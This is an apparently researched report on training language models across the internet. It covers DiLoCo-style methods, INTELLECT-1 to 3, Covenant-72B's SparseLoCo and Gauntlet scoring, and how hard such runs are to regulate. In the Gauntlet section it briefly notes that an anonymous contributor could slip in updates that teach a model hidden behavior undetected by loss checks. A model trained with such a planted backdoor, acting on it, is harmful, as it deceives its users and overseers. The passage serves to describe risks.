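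Other teams have found a less regular pattern. Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MuLoCo*, tuned models from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters and found that the penalty shrank consistently with model size only when they used 16 replicas. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that long intervals between merges hurt larger models more. Increasing H from 100 to 1,000 made little difference to a 160-million-parameter model but raised the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter one from 18.65 to 28.17. The two models were trained on different text, and at H = 1,000 the larger one merged only about 19 times, which may be too few for outer momentum to work. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a big model can always go longer between merges.

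### Changing the optimizer

If AdamW wastes much of the replicas' work, another inner optimizer might waste less. Thérien and colleagues tried Muon, which rescales the update to each parameter matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction. They presented the resulting method, MuLoCo, at ICML 2026.

Researchers tested the effect of averaging by resuming training from the same saved model with different numbers of replicas and comparing the resulting pseudo-gradients with that of a single replica using the whole batch. Muon's pseudo-gradients were closer in direction to the single-replica result than AdamW's, and the similarity fell more slowly as replicas were added. AdamW's steps also varied erratically in size from one replica to another, so some counted for more in the average than others, while Muon's stayed nearly constant in size.

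With one or two replicas, both methods beat their own data-parallel versions. With more than two, both fell behind, but MuLoCo's gap grew more slowly. Muon added less than 1 percent to training time and required storing three numbers per parameter instead of four. In the largest test, a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 305 billion tokens, MuLoCo did nearly as well with 16 replicas as with one. The 16-replica run also equaled data parallelism with AdamW on standard benchmarks, though AdamW is weaker than Muon even in a single data center.

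Two newer optimizers do better with many replicas. SOAP and SPlus both keep a running record of how the gradients in each matrix vary together, and use it to spread the noise more evenly over all directions. Belilovsky and colleagues compared them on the 512-million-parameter model, merging every 30 steps:

| Inner optimizer | Data parallelism | 8 replicas | 64 replicas | 96 replicas | Rise at 96 replicas |
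|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.881 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.738 | 2.787 | 7.7% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.649 | 2.676 | 4.4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.646 | 2.663 | 2.1% |

The last column compares each optimizer with itself, which makes SPlus look better than it is. A developer with one data center would choose SOAP and reach a loss of 2.563. Judging by how much SOAP's loss fell between the two model sizes, a developer with 96 replicas and SPlus would need about 2.4 times the computation to match that. Epoch AI's formula, M^0.195, gives the same figure for 96 replicas. The formula therefore greatly underestimates the extra computation needed with AdamW, but is about right, at this scale, for the best optimizer now available.

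Developers can also keep AdamW and change the averaging. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compares the outer step to merging models specialized for different tasks, where conflicting changes interfere with each other. Interference gets worse with more models and longer separate training, much as in DiLoCo. The paper's method, IsoLoCo, averages the pseudo-gradients as usual and then evens out the strength of the result across directions. In tests with up to 128 replicas, its advantage over DiLoCo grew with the number of replicas. Belilovsky and colleagues later improved it by having AdamW average gradient sizes over more steps when there are more replicas. With this change, IsoLoCo reached a loss of 2.702 at 512 million parameters and 64 replicas, which was better than Muon's 2.738 but worse than SOAP and SPlus.

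### Gossip: less waiting, looser agreement

Factored Gossip DiLoCo, also presented at ICML 2026, addresses the time replicas lose waiting for each other. In gossip methods, replicas average with one or a few others at a time and never fully match. Each round of random pairing roughly halves their squared distance from the common average. If a connection fails, two replicas only stay further apart for a while, whereas an exchange among all replicas may have to restart.

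Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues split the outer step into two exchanges. In the first, all replicas average their parameters in the background while they carry on with the next round of training. In the second, pairs of replicas stop to average their latest pseudo-gradients. The background exchange can run without the second, but not the other way round: if pairs averaged only their pseudo-gradients, the replicas' parameters could drift apart without limit. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens with eight replicas and H = 100, and simulated how busy the chips would be on slow connections:

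| Method | Perplexity | Utilization at 100 Mbps | Utilization at 200 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Pairs only, for both exchanges | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
| Background averaging only | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| Background averaging, then pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |

At 200 Mbps, processing a trillion tokens would take about 16 weeks with background averaging alone, compared with 29 weeks for DiLoCo. Gossip suits slow and unreliable connections, but it produces a somewhat worse model than DiLoCo, and the gap grows with the number of replicas. In shorter runs on 10 billion tokens, going from 8 replicas to 16 with the same total batch raised perplexity from 18.65 to 19.99 for DiLoCo, and from 19.37 to 22.24 when replicas averaged only in pairs.

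### The memory limit

With any of these methods, every replica still has to hold the whole model. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues gave each replica a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, and training their 1.5-billion-parameter model filled about three-quarters of it. Epoch AI points out that participants with little memory limit the size of the model for everyone.

Hugging Face's estimate for training a 405-billion-parameter model works out to 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A site with one server of eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so it could hold at most 40 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because training also needs memory for intermediate results. Adding more such sites increases computing power but doesn't raise this limit.

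The extra computation can then only go into more text. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. A 40-billion-parameter model would need about 42 trillion tokens to use the same computation, more than 1,000 per parameter. DiLoCo itself seems to tolerate long training, but a small model gains less and less from each additional token. The supply of text is also limited. Thérien and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 trillion available tokens. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times the computation used to train Llama 3 70B.

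The limit affects mixture-of-experts models most, because each replica must store all the parameters, including those a given token doesn't use. At 16 bytes per parameter, one replica of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 135 H100 chips. SOAP and SPlus, the best optimizers for many replicas, need even more memory because they store additional records for each matrix. A data center can easily spread these records over many chips, but a single server may have no room for them. Small sites can avoid the limit only by dividing the model among themselves, which again requires them to exchange data at every step.

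## INTELLECT-1: a 10-billion-parameter model trained across borders

Researchers ran most of the experiments on DiLoCo's drawbacks in data centers, where they could only simulate a slow connection. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a San Francisco startup that rents out computing power and builds training software, tried the method on the public internet. It began with a small model on four servers and then trained INTELLECT-1.

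### OpenDiLoCo: four servers in three countries

*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) began by repeating Google DeepMind's main experiment with a model of 150 million parameters. Eight replicas that merged every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism with the same computation. But these replicas, which started from random parameters, were still well behind at 44,000 steps and caught up only at the very end of the 88,000-step run.

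The same weakness appeared at 1.1 billion parameters, in a run of 44,000 steps with four replicas. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo reached 10.76 when the replicas merged every 125 steps and 11.14 when they merged every 500. The workshop abstract of *OpenDiLoCo* warned that DiLoCo is not necessarily a substitute for data parallelism, because it uses computation less efficiently in shorter runs.

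In the cross-border test, the team put one replica of the 1.1-billion-parameter model on each of four servers, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. (The workshop abstract refers to four countries, but these locations are in three.) The connections between the servers carried 127 to 935 Mbps. The servers trained for about 67.5 minutes at a time, then spent 5 minutes, or 6.9 percent of the total time, exchanging pseudo-gradients. Some also had to wait for slower servers, although each had eight H100 chips.

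Each server belonged to a different cloud provider, which would have seen only a burst of traffic every hour or so. Someone using compute structuring would split a much larger run across providers in the same way.

### The run

INTELLECT-1 trained for 42 days in October and November 2024. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), the run started with 4 nodes and grew to as many as 14. Each node was a server with eight H100 chips and its own replica of the model, so the run used up to 112 chips. The nodes were in up to eight data centers, in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia. The report's text names only one of the five countries, the United States.

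The model has 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its size was

C ≈ 6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Training INTELLECT-1 took about a hundredth of the computation used for Llama 3 70B. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the computation used in frontier runs. INTELLECT-1 was at the bottom of that range.

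The replicas merged every 100 steps, an interval the team considered cautious. They sent their pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per parameter instead of 32, so total traffic fell by a factor of 400 (100 × 4) compared with data parallelism. The nodes averaged the pseudo-gradients in a ring, each adding its own numbers to the data it received and passing the result to its neighbor. Links sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason and held up the whole ring, so a background program kept measuring the bandwidth between nodes and looked for the node order that made the slowest link as fast as possible.

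Distance made a large difference to the time each exchange took:

| Location of the nodes | Training between exchanges | Median time per exchange | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 minutes | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 38 minutes | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 38 minutes | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Some of the global exchanges took twice as long as the median. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1*, the launch announcement, had given more optimistic figures before the run: less than a minute per exchange and 98 percent utilization.

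The global figure of 469 seconds implies a fairly modest connection, averaging about 320 Mbps. At 8 bits per parameter, a pseudo-gradient is 80 billion bits. In a ring, each node sends almost twice that, about 150 billion bits, because the data goes around once to add up the numbers and again to distribute the sum. Few homes have a server with eight H100s, but on a 60 Mbps home connection the exchange would take about 42 minutes, and the chips would be idle for more than half the time.

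The 83 percent utilization figure reflects only time spent waiting for exchanges, so it leaves out a lot of other lost time. The team reached step 74,700 about 80 percent of the way through, which implies about 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. At 46 minutes per round, the run would have taken just under 30 days, but it took 42. Pauses, failures and restarts probably account for most of the difference.

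Some of the pauses were to let new nodes join. A new node had to download the current model and optimizer records from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The other nodes could keep training during the download, but the new node's loss then jumped slightly in its first steps. The team instead paused the whole run whenever a node joined, which was practical because this happened only every few days.

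Departures were quicker to handle. Every node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed in the middle of an exchange, the others tried again without it. This worked for single failures, but when 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at once, training became unstable and the team restored a saved copy of the model.

### How good the model was

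Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with models that other developers had trained in single clusters. The table adds each model's training computation, calculated with the formula 6ND. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, each with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

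| Model | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4.2 × 10²² | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLM360 Amber | 5.5 × 10²² | 24.5 | 74.1 | 42.8 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 × 10²² | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.3 × 10²² | 26.2 | 78.2 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.8 × 10²² | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |

INTELLECT-1 did better than Falcon-7B and Amber on the two sets of exam questions, and worse than both on HellaSwag. LLaMA-13B took only 30 percent more computation and was clearly better on all three. The closest match overall is probably LLaMA-7B, which took 30 percent less. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) retested some of these models under uniform conditions in *Covenant-72B*, a report on a later and larger run. They found a similar gap on MMLU, where INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 and LLaMA 2 7B scored 41.7.

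This is roughly what the scaling results for DiLoCo would predict. If M replicas need M^0.195 times the computation, 14 replicas need about 1.7 times as much, so 6 × 10²² FLOP spread over 14 nodes is equivalent to about 3.6 × 10²² in one data center. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the models learned from different data. The other models in the table date from 2023, and INTELLECT-1 came more than a year later. Over half of its training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a newer collection of educational web pages that ought to help with exam questions, so only matching LLaMA-7B is a little disappointing.

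Epoch AI's comparison is more favorable to INTELLECT-1, which scores about the same on Epoch's general capability scale as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation. Nobody trained the same model on the same text in one data center, which is the only comparison that would isolate the effect of spreading out the run.

Prime Intellect's chat version of INTELLECT-1 scored much higher on MMLU, at 49.9. Its later training drew on outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained in the usual way, so the gain isn't evidence for distributed pretraining.

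### Many owners, one developer

Thirty contributors provided computing power, but they did not control the run. Lidin and colleagues describe INTELLECT-1 as "permissioned", with a list of approved participants. At launch, contributors had to go through Prime Intellect's own platform, though the company promised to make it easier later for them to connect their own hardware. The technical report also calls contributors "sponsors". Some may have paid for servers they neither owned nor housed, so a contributor's country was not necessarily where the chips were. The acknowledgements list companies such as Hugging Face alongside pseudonyms such as "washout_segment_0b".

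Prime Intellect designed the model, chose the training text, wrote the software and decided when to go back to a saved copy. All the nodes communicated over one private network, and a central record showed which were still running.

Spreading INTELLECT-1 over five countries limited what each host country could do. If one had shut down the nodes on its territory, the run would have continued elsewhere, perhaps after a restart. The authorities where Prime Intellect was based could still have regulated the company directly. It was easy to find, since it invited the public to take part and showed the run's progress on a public dashboard.

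### INTELLECT-2: letting strangers generate the answers

Prime Intellect's next large run, INTELLECT-2, was open to anyone with suitable hardware. It used reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, which usually comes first. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the more successful kinds of answer more likely. The run started with QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*).

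Contributors around the world ran the model to generate answers. Trusted machines checked that they had done this honestly, and one trusted cluster used the accepted answers to update the model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part.

For each round, the cluster sent the contributors a new 62-gigabyte copy of the model, which took 14 minutes on average. In the main experiment, enough verified answers came back within another 29 minutes. The cluster trained on each batch for about 21 minutes while the contributors worked on a later one, so its chips were seldom idle.

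Generating answers is easier to spread out than pretraining because contributors never have to combine their work with each other's. A contributor to INTELLECT-2 sent back mostly text, rather than a pseudo-gradient as large as the model. Each round used 4,096 answers. At four bytes per token, they would have totaled only about half a gigabyte even if every answer had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens.

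Delay also does less damage. The cluster trained on answers generated by a version of the model at least two updates old, but the model can still learn from a correct solution that a slightly older version produced. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers up to four updates old worked as well as fresh ones.

Contributors also need less memory. A machine that generates answers has to hold little more than the parameters, which take up 62 gigabytes for this model. Training it takes about 512 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter. Machines that could never hold a full training replica, including consumer hardware, can therefore contribute.

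Because strangers could contribute, the system had to guard against cheats who might save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short. Contributors had to submit a compact record of the model's internal calculations with each answer. A validator could repeat these calculations up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated the text, because it could process a finished answer all at once instead of one token at a time. It also checked only a random sample. The system assigned the problems so nobody could pick easy ones, and it expelled contributors whose work failed the checks.

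The contributors performed about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, so measuring the cluster alone would have missed about four-fifths of the run's computation. But every change to the model happened at that cluster, and Prime Intellect also ran the central service that assigned tasks. Shutting down either the cluster or the service would have stopped the run.

INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than its starting model, QwQ-32B. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test. It gained 0.1 points on the 2025 edition of the same competition and got slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already been through. The run showed that the logistics work, but not how much a weaker starting model would gain.

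### INTELLECT-3: back to one cluster

In November 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters. The team again started from another company's model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025). This time all the training took place over two months on a single cluster of 512 NVIDIA H200 chips, with 400 Gbps links between servers. For reinforcement learning, the team used 44 servers to generate answers and 16 to train.

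INTELLECT-3 beat the model it was compared with by much more than INTELLECT-2 had. It scored 90.8 on the 2024 mathematics competition and 69.3 on programming, while Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model scored 84.6 and 61.5. INTELLECT-3 also had a different starting model from INTELLECT-2, more varied problems and a large additional stage of training on worked examples, so the larger gain isn't due to the cluster alone.

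A distributed version might have been possible even over slow connections. At two bytes per parameter, the model is 212 gigabytes and would have taken about 48 minutes to reach contributors at the speed of INTELLECT-2's broadcasts. A training step took 25 minutes, so the answers would have been a few updates out of date, and the team's settings allowed up to eight. But one cluster was simpler, and contributors would have needed much more memory than before. Epoch AI sees the run as preparation for larger decentralized ones, but the run also shows that a company with a good method for distributing this work may still prefer to use one cluster.

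*INTELLECT-1 Release* states that Prime Intellect hoped to scale its approach to frontier models. The company does not appear to have pretrained another model across borders since. In July 2025 it published four million worked solutions that contributors had generated together. Generating them was another task that did not require merging replicas. The company's list of announcements up to June 2026 has no INTELLECT model after the third, and most recent entries concern reinforcement learning and AI agents.

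The change of direction has been a commercial success. The company raised $130 million in July 2026 from investors including NVIDIA, Intel and Dell, and reported annualized revenue of over $100 million, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). Its customers pay for computing power and for tools to train and run models. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes one of its latest large projects, in which more than 2,000 AI agents spent two weeks rewriting the company's agent software.

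## Covenant-72B: a run open to anyone with enough hardware

Prime Intellect approved every participant in INTELLECT-1. In March 2026, another startup, Covenant AI, announced Covenant-72B, a model seven times as large. Anyone who could supply a powerful enough server could help pretrain it without approval.

The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them public web text, so the run's size was

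C ≈ 6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

This is eight times the computation of INTELLECT-1 and about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run. In an average round, 24.4 of them submitted work and 16.9 had their work included in the model. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight B200 chips, a newer and faster NVIDIA model than the H100. About 135 chips therefore contributed at any one time, not many more than the 112 at INTELLECT-1's peak. Covenant-72B got further than INTELLECT-1 mainly because its chips were faster and the run lasted longer. It took about 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes each, or three months.

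The hardware requirement comes partly from memory, because every participant trained a full replica of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a replica needs about 1,160 gigabytes of memory, and a server with eight B200s has about 1,440.

### SparseLoCo: sending only the largest changes

A model of this size is hard to send even when exchanges are rare. At INTELLECT-1's 8 bits per parameter, uploading one pseudo-gradient at 110 Mbps would take almost an hour and a half. Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, sends only one number in 64 and keeps the rest for later exchanges.

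A round begins as in DiLoCo. Each replica takes 30 inner steps with AdamW and computes its pseudo-gradient Δ(t). It then adds the changes it has not yet sent, which it stores in a record e that starts at zero:

a(t) = 0.95 × e(t−1) + Δ(t)

Next, the replica divides each parameter matrix into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 numbers. From each block it picks the 64 numbers furthest from zero and rounds them to one of four levels, so that each takes up 2 bits. These rounded numbers are its message m(t). Everything else, including the rounding errors, goes back into the record:

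e(t) = a(t) − m(t)

Finally, all replicas average the messages and subtract the result from the shared parameters:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α × average of m(t)

Covenant AI kept α, the outer learning rate, at 1 for most of the run.

Storing the remainder for later rounds is called error feedback, and it means that a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. Suppose a block had only four numbers and the replica could send one of them. If the first pseudo-gradient is (0.9, 0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the replica sends 0.9 and stores the other three. If the next one is (0.3, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1), the second number becomes 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.875, the largest of the four, so the replica sends it.

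The message must also give the position of each number in its block, which takes 12 bits because there are 4,096 positions. A compressed block therefore takes up 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, about 146 times less than the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits of the same block uncompressed. Positions make up most of the message. A more compact code could in theory shorten them to about 7.4 bits each, but Lidin and colleagues found that codes close to this limit slowed the system down too much.

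Earlier attempts to send only some of the numbers, including the one in Streaming DiLoCo, had hurt the model. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, the paper that introduced SparseLoCo, suggests that this happens because outer momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that are sent, until they dominate the updates. SparseLoCo therefore has no outer momentum. Error feedback has a similar effect, because it also adds up changes that point the same way round after round.

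In tests with a 512-million-parameter model and eight replicas that merged every 15 steps, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76, or 2.87 without its outer momentum. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 while sending 3 percent of the numbers, close to data parallelism's 2.69. Sending a random 3 percent instead gave 2.98, so the choice of numbers matters a great deal. Rounding the numbers to 2 bits did no measurable harm, but rounding them to 1 bit ruined the model.

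The 72-billion-parameter run used harsher compression than these tests favor. It sent 1.56 percent of the numbers, merged every 30 steps and had up to 20 replicas. The nearest small-scale results are for the 512-million-parameter model with 16 replicas:

| Method | Loss, merging every 15 steps | Loss, merging every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 2.77 | 2.87 |
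| SparseLoCo, sending 1.56% | 2.76 | 2.92 |
| SparseLoCo, best share tested | 2.74 | 2.80 |

When replicas train alone for longer, there is more information to share, and the harm from sending so few numbers begins to outweigh the benefit. Covenant AI probably gave up some quality to keep its messages small, although nobody knows how these results carry over to a model 140 times larger.

### Twenty minutes of training, seventy seconds of waiting

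Each participant uploaded its message to its own online storage at the American company Cloudflare and downloaded the others' messages from there, so participants never connected to one another directly. This avoids the problems that INTELLECT-1 had with slow links, where one participant's bad connection could hold up a whole ring.

Training took a fixed 20 minutes in every round. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange then took 70 seconds on average, over connections of at most 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads. Compute utilization was therefore 94.5 percent, compared with 83 percent for INTELLECT-1's global configuration.

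However, these speeds are hard to reconcile with the compression. At 896 bits per block, a message for the whole model is about 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 Mbps would take 145 seconds, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbps would take another ten minutes. Utilization would then be about 62 percent.

There are at least two possible explanations. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* describes the 70 seconds as a test measurement on a 70-billion-parameter model, and the test may have used smaller messages. Alternatively, the figures may be in megabytes per second rather than megabits, which would make the speeds eight times higher. The exchange would then take about a minute and a half, close to the reported time, but participants would need download speeds of 4 Gbps, which data centers that rent out B200 servers usually have.

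The amount each contributor downloads also grows with the number of contributors, because everyone fetches everyone else's message. With around 73 contributors, each would download as much as in a ring exchange of complete 8-bit pseudo-gradients. A central server could add up the messages and send out only the total, but then the run would depend on that server.

### Gauntlet: paying strangers for useful work

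An open run attracts people who want the reward without doing the work. Covenant AI addresses this with a scoring system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its first use, on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own digital currency, TAO, for AI-related work. Bittensor records participants and their payments on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers.

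INTELLECT-2 checked whether contributors had done exactly the calculation it had asked for. Gauntlet only checks whether a contribution improves the model. A machine called the validator applies the contribution to the current model and measures the loss L on a small random sample of text before and after:

LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − b × m)

Here m is the participant's message and b is a small step size. A positive score means the contribution helped. Participants can use different hardware or process more text than required, and they earn more if this works.

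The scores fluctuate from round to round, and testing every participant each time would be too slow. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator compared five participants per round and entered only their order into a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which can rank players who rarely play each other.

A cheat could still copy someone else's upload, or register several times and submit the same work. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of the training text. A participant who has trained on that portion should improve the model more on it than on other text. The validator records +1 when this happens and −1 when it doesn't, and keeps a running average. A copier gets about as many +1s as −1s, so its average stays near zero. The final score is this average multiplied by the rating, so copying earns almost nothing.

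The validator also runs checks that take less computation, which lets it cover many more participants. It checks that each upload arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's parameters with its own to see whether the two models still match. Every failed check cuts the participant's running average by a quarter.

Payment is proportional to the square of a participant's lead over the lowest score, so someone with twice the lead of another gets four times the money. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that a person with ten chips would pool them into one strong contribution instead of registering ten weak ones. The rule is a sensible way to limit the number of replicas, but it also rewards larger sites and discourages the small ones that would be hardest for a government to find.

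The trial run took 20,000 rounds, and its model did about as well as one trained conventionally with AdamW. Both scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, and on a set of easy science questions the trial model scored 59.2 against the conventional model's 58.9. The comparison is loose because participants in the trial could process as much text as they liked. Their total may have been from 100 to 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion for the conventional model.

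Sabotage is harder to prevent than laziness. A single huge update could wreck the model before the validator reacts, so Covenant-72B rescaled contributions to keep any one from dominating the average. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behavior. In principle, a contributor could submit updates that improve the model on ordinary text while teaching it some hidden behavior, and a test of average loss would not reveal this.

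### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against two other models trained over the internet and two of similar size trained in ordinary clusters. Consilience 40B comes from the startup Nous Research, LLM360 K2 from an open research project, and LLaMA-2-70B from Meta. WinoGrande, the last test in the table, measures whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Computation is again calculated as 6ND.

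| Model | Trained over | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 | 63.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 | 80.4 |

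Covenant-72B performs far better than the other models trained over the internet. It roughly matches K2 with slightly less computation. It used 43 percent less computation than LLaMA-2-70B and comes close to it on exam questions, but is clearly behind it on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU depends on a short final stage of pretraining. Covenant AI ended pretraining with about 14 billion tokens (just over 1 percent of the total) of selected text, including worked instructions, code and mathematics. This raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, while the HellaSwag score fell slightly. Before that stage, Covenant-72B was behind both cluster-trained models on MMLU.

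The comparison is also uncontrolled. As with INTELLECT-1, nobody trained a matching model in one data center, which would have cost about as much as the original run. Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023 and K2 followed in 2024, so Covenant AI had better public data and more recent methods to work with. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences between these models mainly to data and training recipes. Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449*, his newsletter on AI research, that people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it looked somewhat old-fashioned in 2026.

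Covenant AI then trained a chat version without the network. It was better than K2's chat version at following instructions and solving hard mathematics problems, but worse at school-level ones, scoring 63.9 against 79.0 for K2's.

### What became of Consilience

Consilience was trained with five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on every test. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing. Nous Research trained it on its own network, Psyche, which then admitted only approved participants. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes how a program on another blockchain, Solana, kept track of the run.

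Psyche's training method grew out of DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum Optimization. In the method that Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues describe in *DeMo* (2024), replicas still exchange data at every step, but each sends only a small part of its momentum record. The replica first rewrites each block of the record as a mixture of wave patterns, much as JPEG does with an image, and sends only the strongest few. It then subtracts what it sent, so the rest stays in the record for later steps, a technique called error feedback. With a 300-million-parameter model, each replica sent 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, and the model performed as well as one trained with AdamW.

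Covenant AI's researchers got a less favorable result for DeMo. In their test on a 512-million-parameter model, DeMo reached a loss of 2.83, while AdamW reached 2.69 and SparseLoCo 2.70. DeMo's messages were smaller than SparseLoCo's, but it sent 15 times as many, so its total traffic was almost nine times higher. Each team compared its own method with someone else's, and their settings differed.

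None of this explains why Consilience scored so low. The evaluated model may have come from the middle of the planned training. Models usually improve noticeably toward the end, when developers lower the learning rate, so the result is weak evidence about DeMo.

Lidin and colleagues called Consilience an ongoing run in March 2026, but Nous Research had apparently stopped it long before. The Psyche Foundation's last published version dates from August 2025, and by October the foundation was releasing only 4-billion-parameter test models. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* refers to the 40-billion-parameter run in the past tense and announces small experiments to find a better recipe. The company also planned to use Psyche to fine-tune a finished model from ByteDance. It later released Hermes 4.3, its first product post-trained entirely on Psyche, according to the company's *Introducing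 Hermes 4.3*. Like Prime Intellect, Nous Research had moved from pretraining to later stages of training.

### The same year in one data center

Covenant-72B was large for an open network but small for 2026. Marin, an open research project with a staff of ten, began a much larger run in August of that year. It is training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion process any given token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, gives the plan as 18 trillion tokens in about three months, on NVIDIA chips at the cloud company CoreWeave. That makes

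C ≈ 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or five times Covenant-72B in about the same time. The chips came from a single donor, the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, and pretraining was due to finish on December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

The difference in quality should be greater than the factor of five suggests, since mixture-of-experts models learn more from the same computation. In theory, an earlier Marin model of this type needed 6.7 times less computation than the project's conventional recipe would have. Covenant AI's participants could not have trained the Marin model with SparseLoCo, because one replica would need about 8,600 gigabytes of memory, or six of the servers that Covenant AI asked for.

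Hall writes that the Marin run has been almost boring, with hardware failures that the system repairs by itself. Covenant AI, by contrast, had to plan around how many participants it could attract. When fewer came than it expected, it extended the training schedule to reach its target number of tokens.

### Who could have stopped the run

People could join Covenant-72B without giving a name or asking permission. Lidin and colleagues counted them by their blockchain numbers, which can pass from one person to another, so the total of 70 is a minimum. These numbers can't be used to tell where a server is or who owns it. A government would have needed information from Cloudflare or the companies that rented out the chips to find them all.

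The run would have been much easier to stop at the center, where Covenant AI chose the model and the text, prepared the data for download and adjusted the training during the run. When progress stalled late in the run, Covenant AI reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. It also limited each round to 20 contributors. The limit kept some participants in reserve in case others dropped out, but once the places were full, adding more servers would not have made the run faster. On average, the system left out three of every ten submissions.

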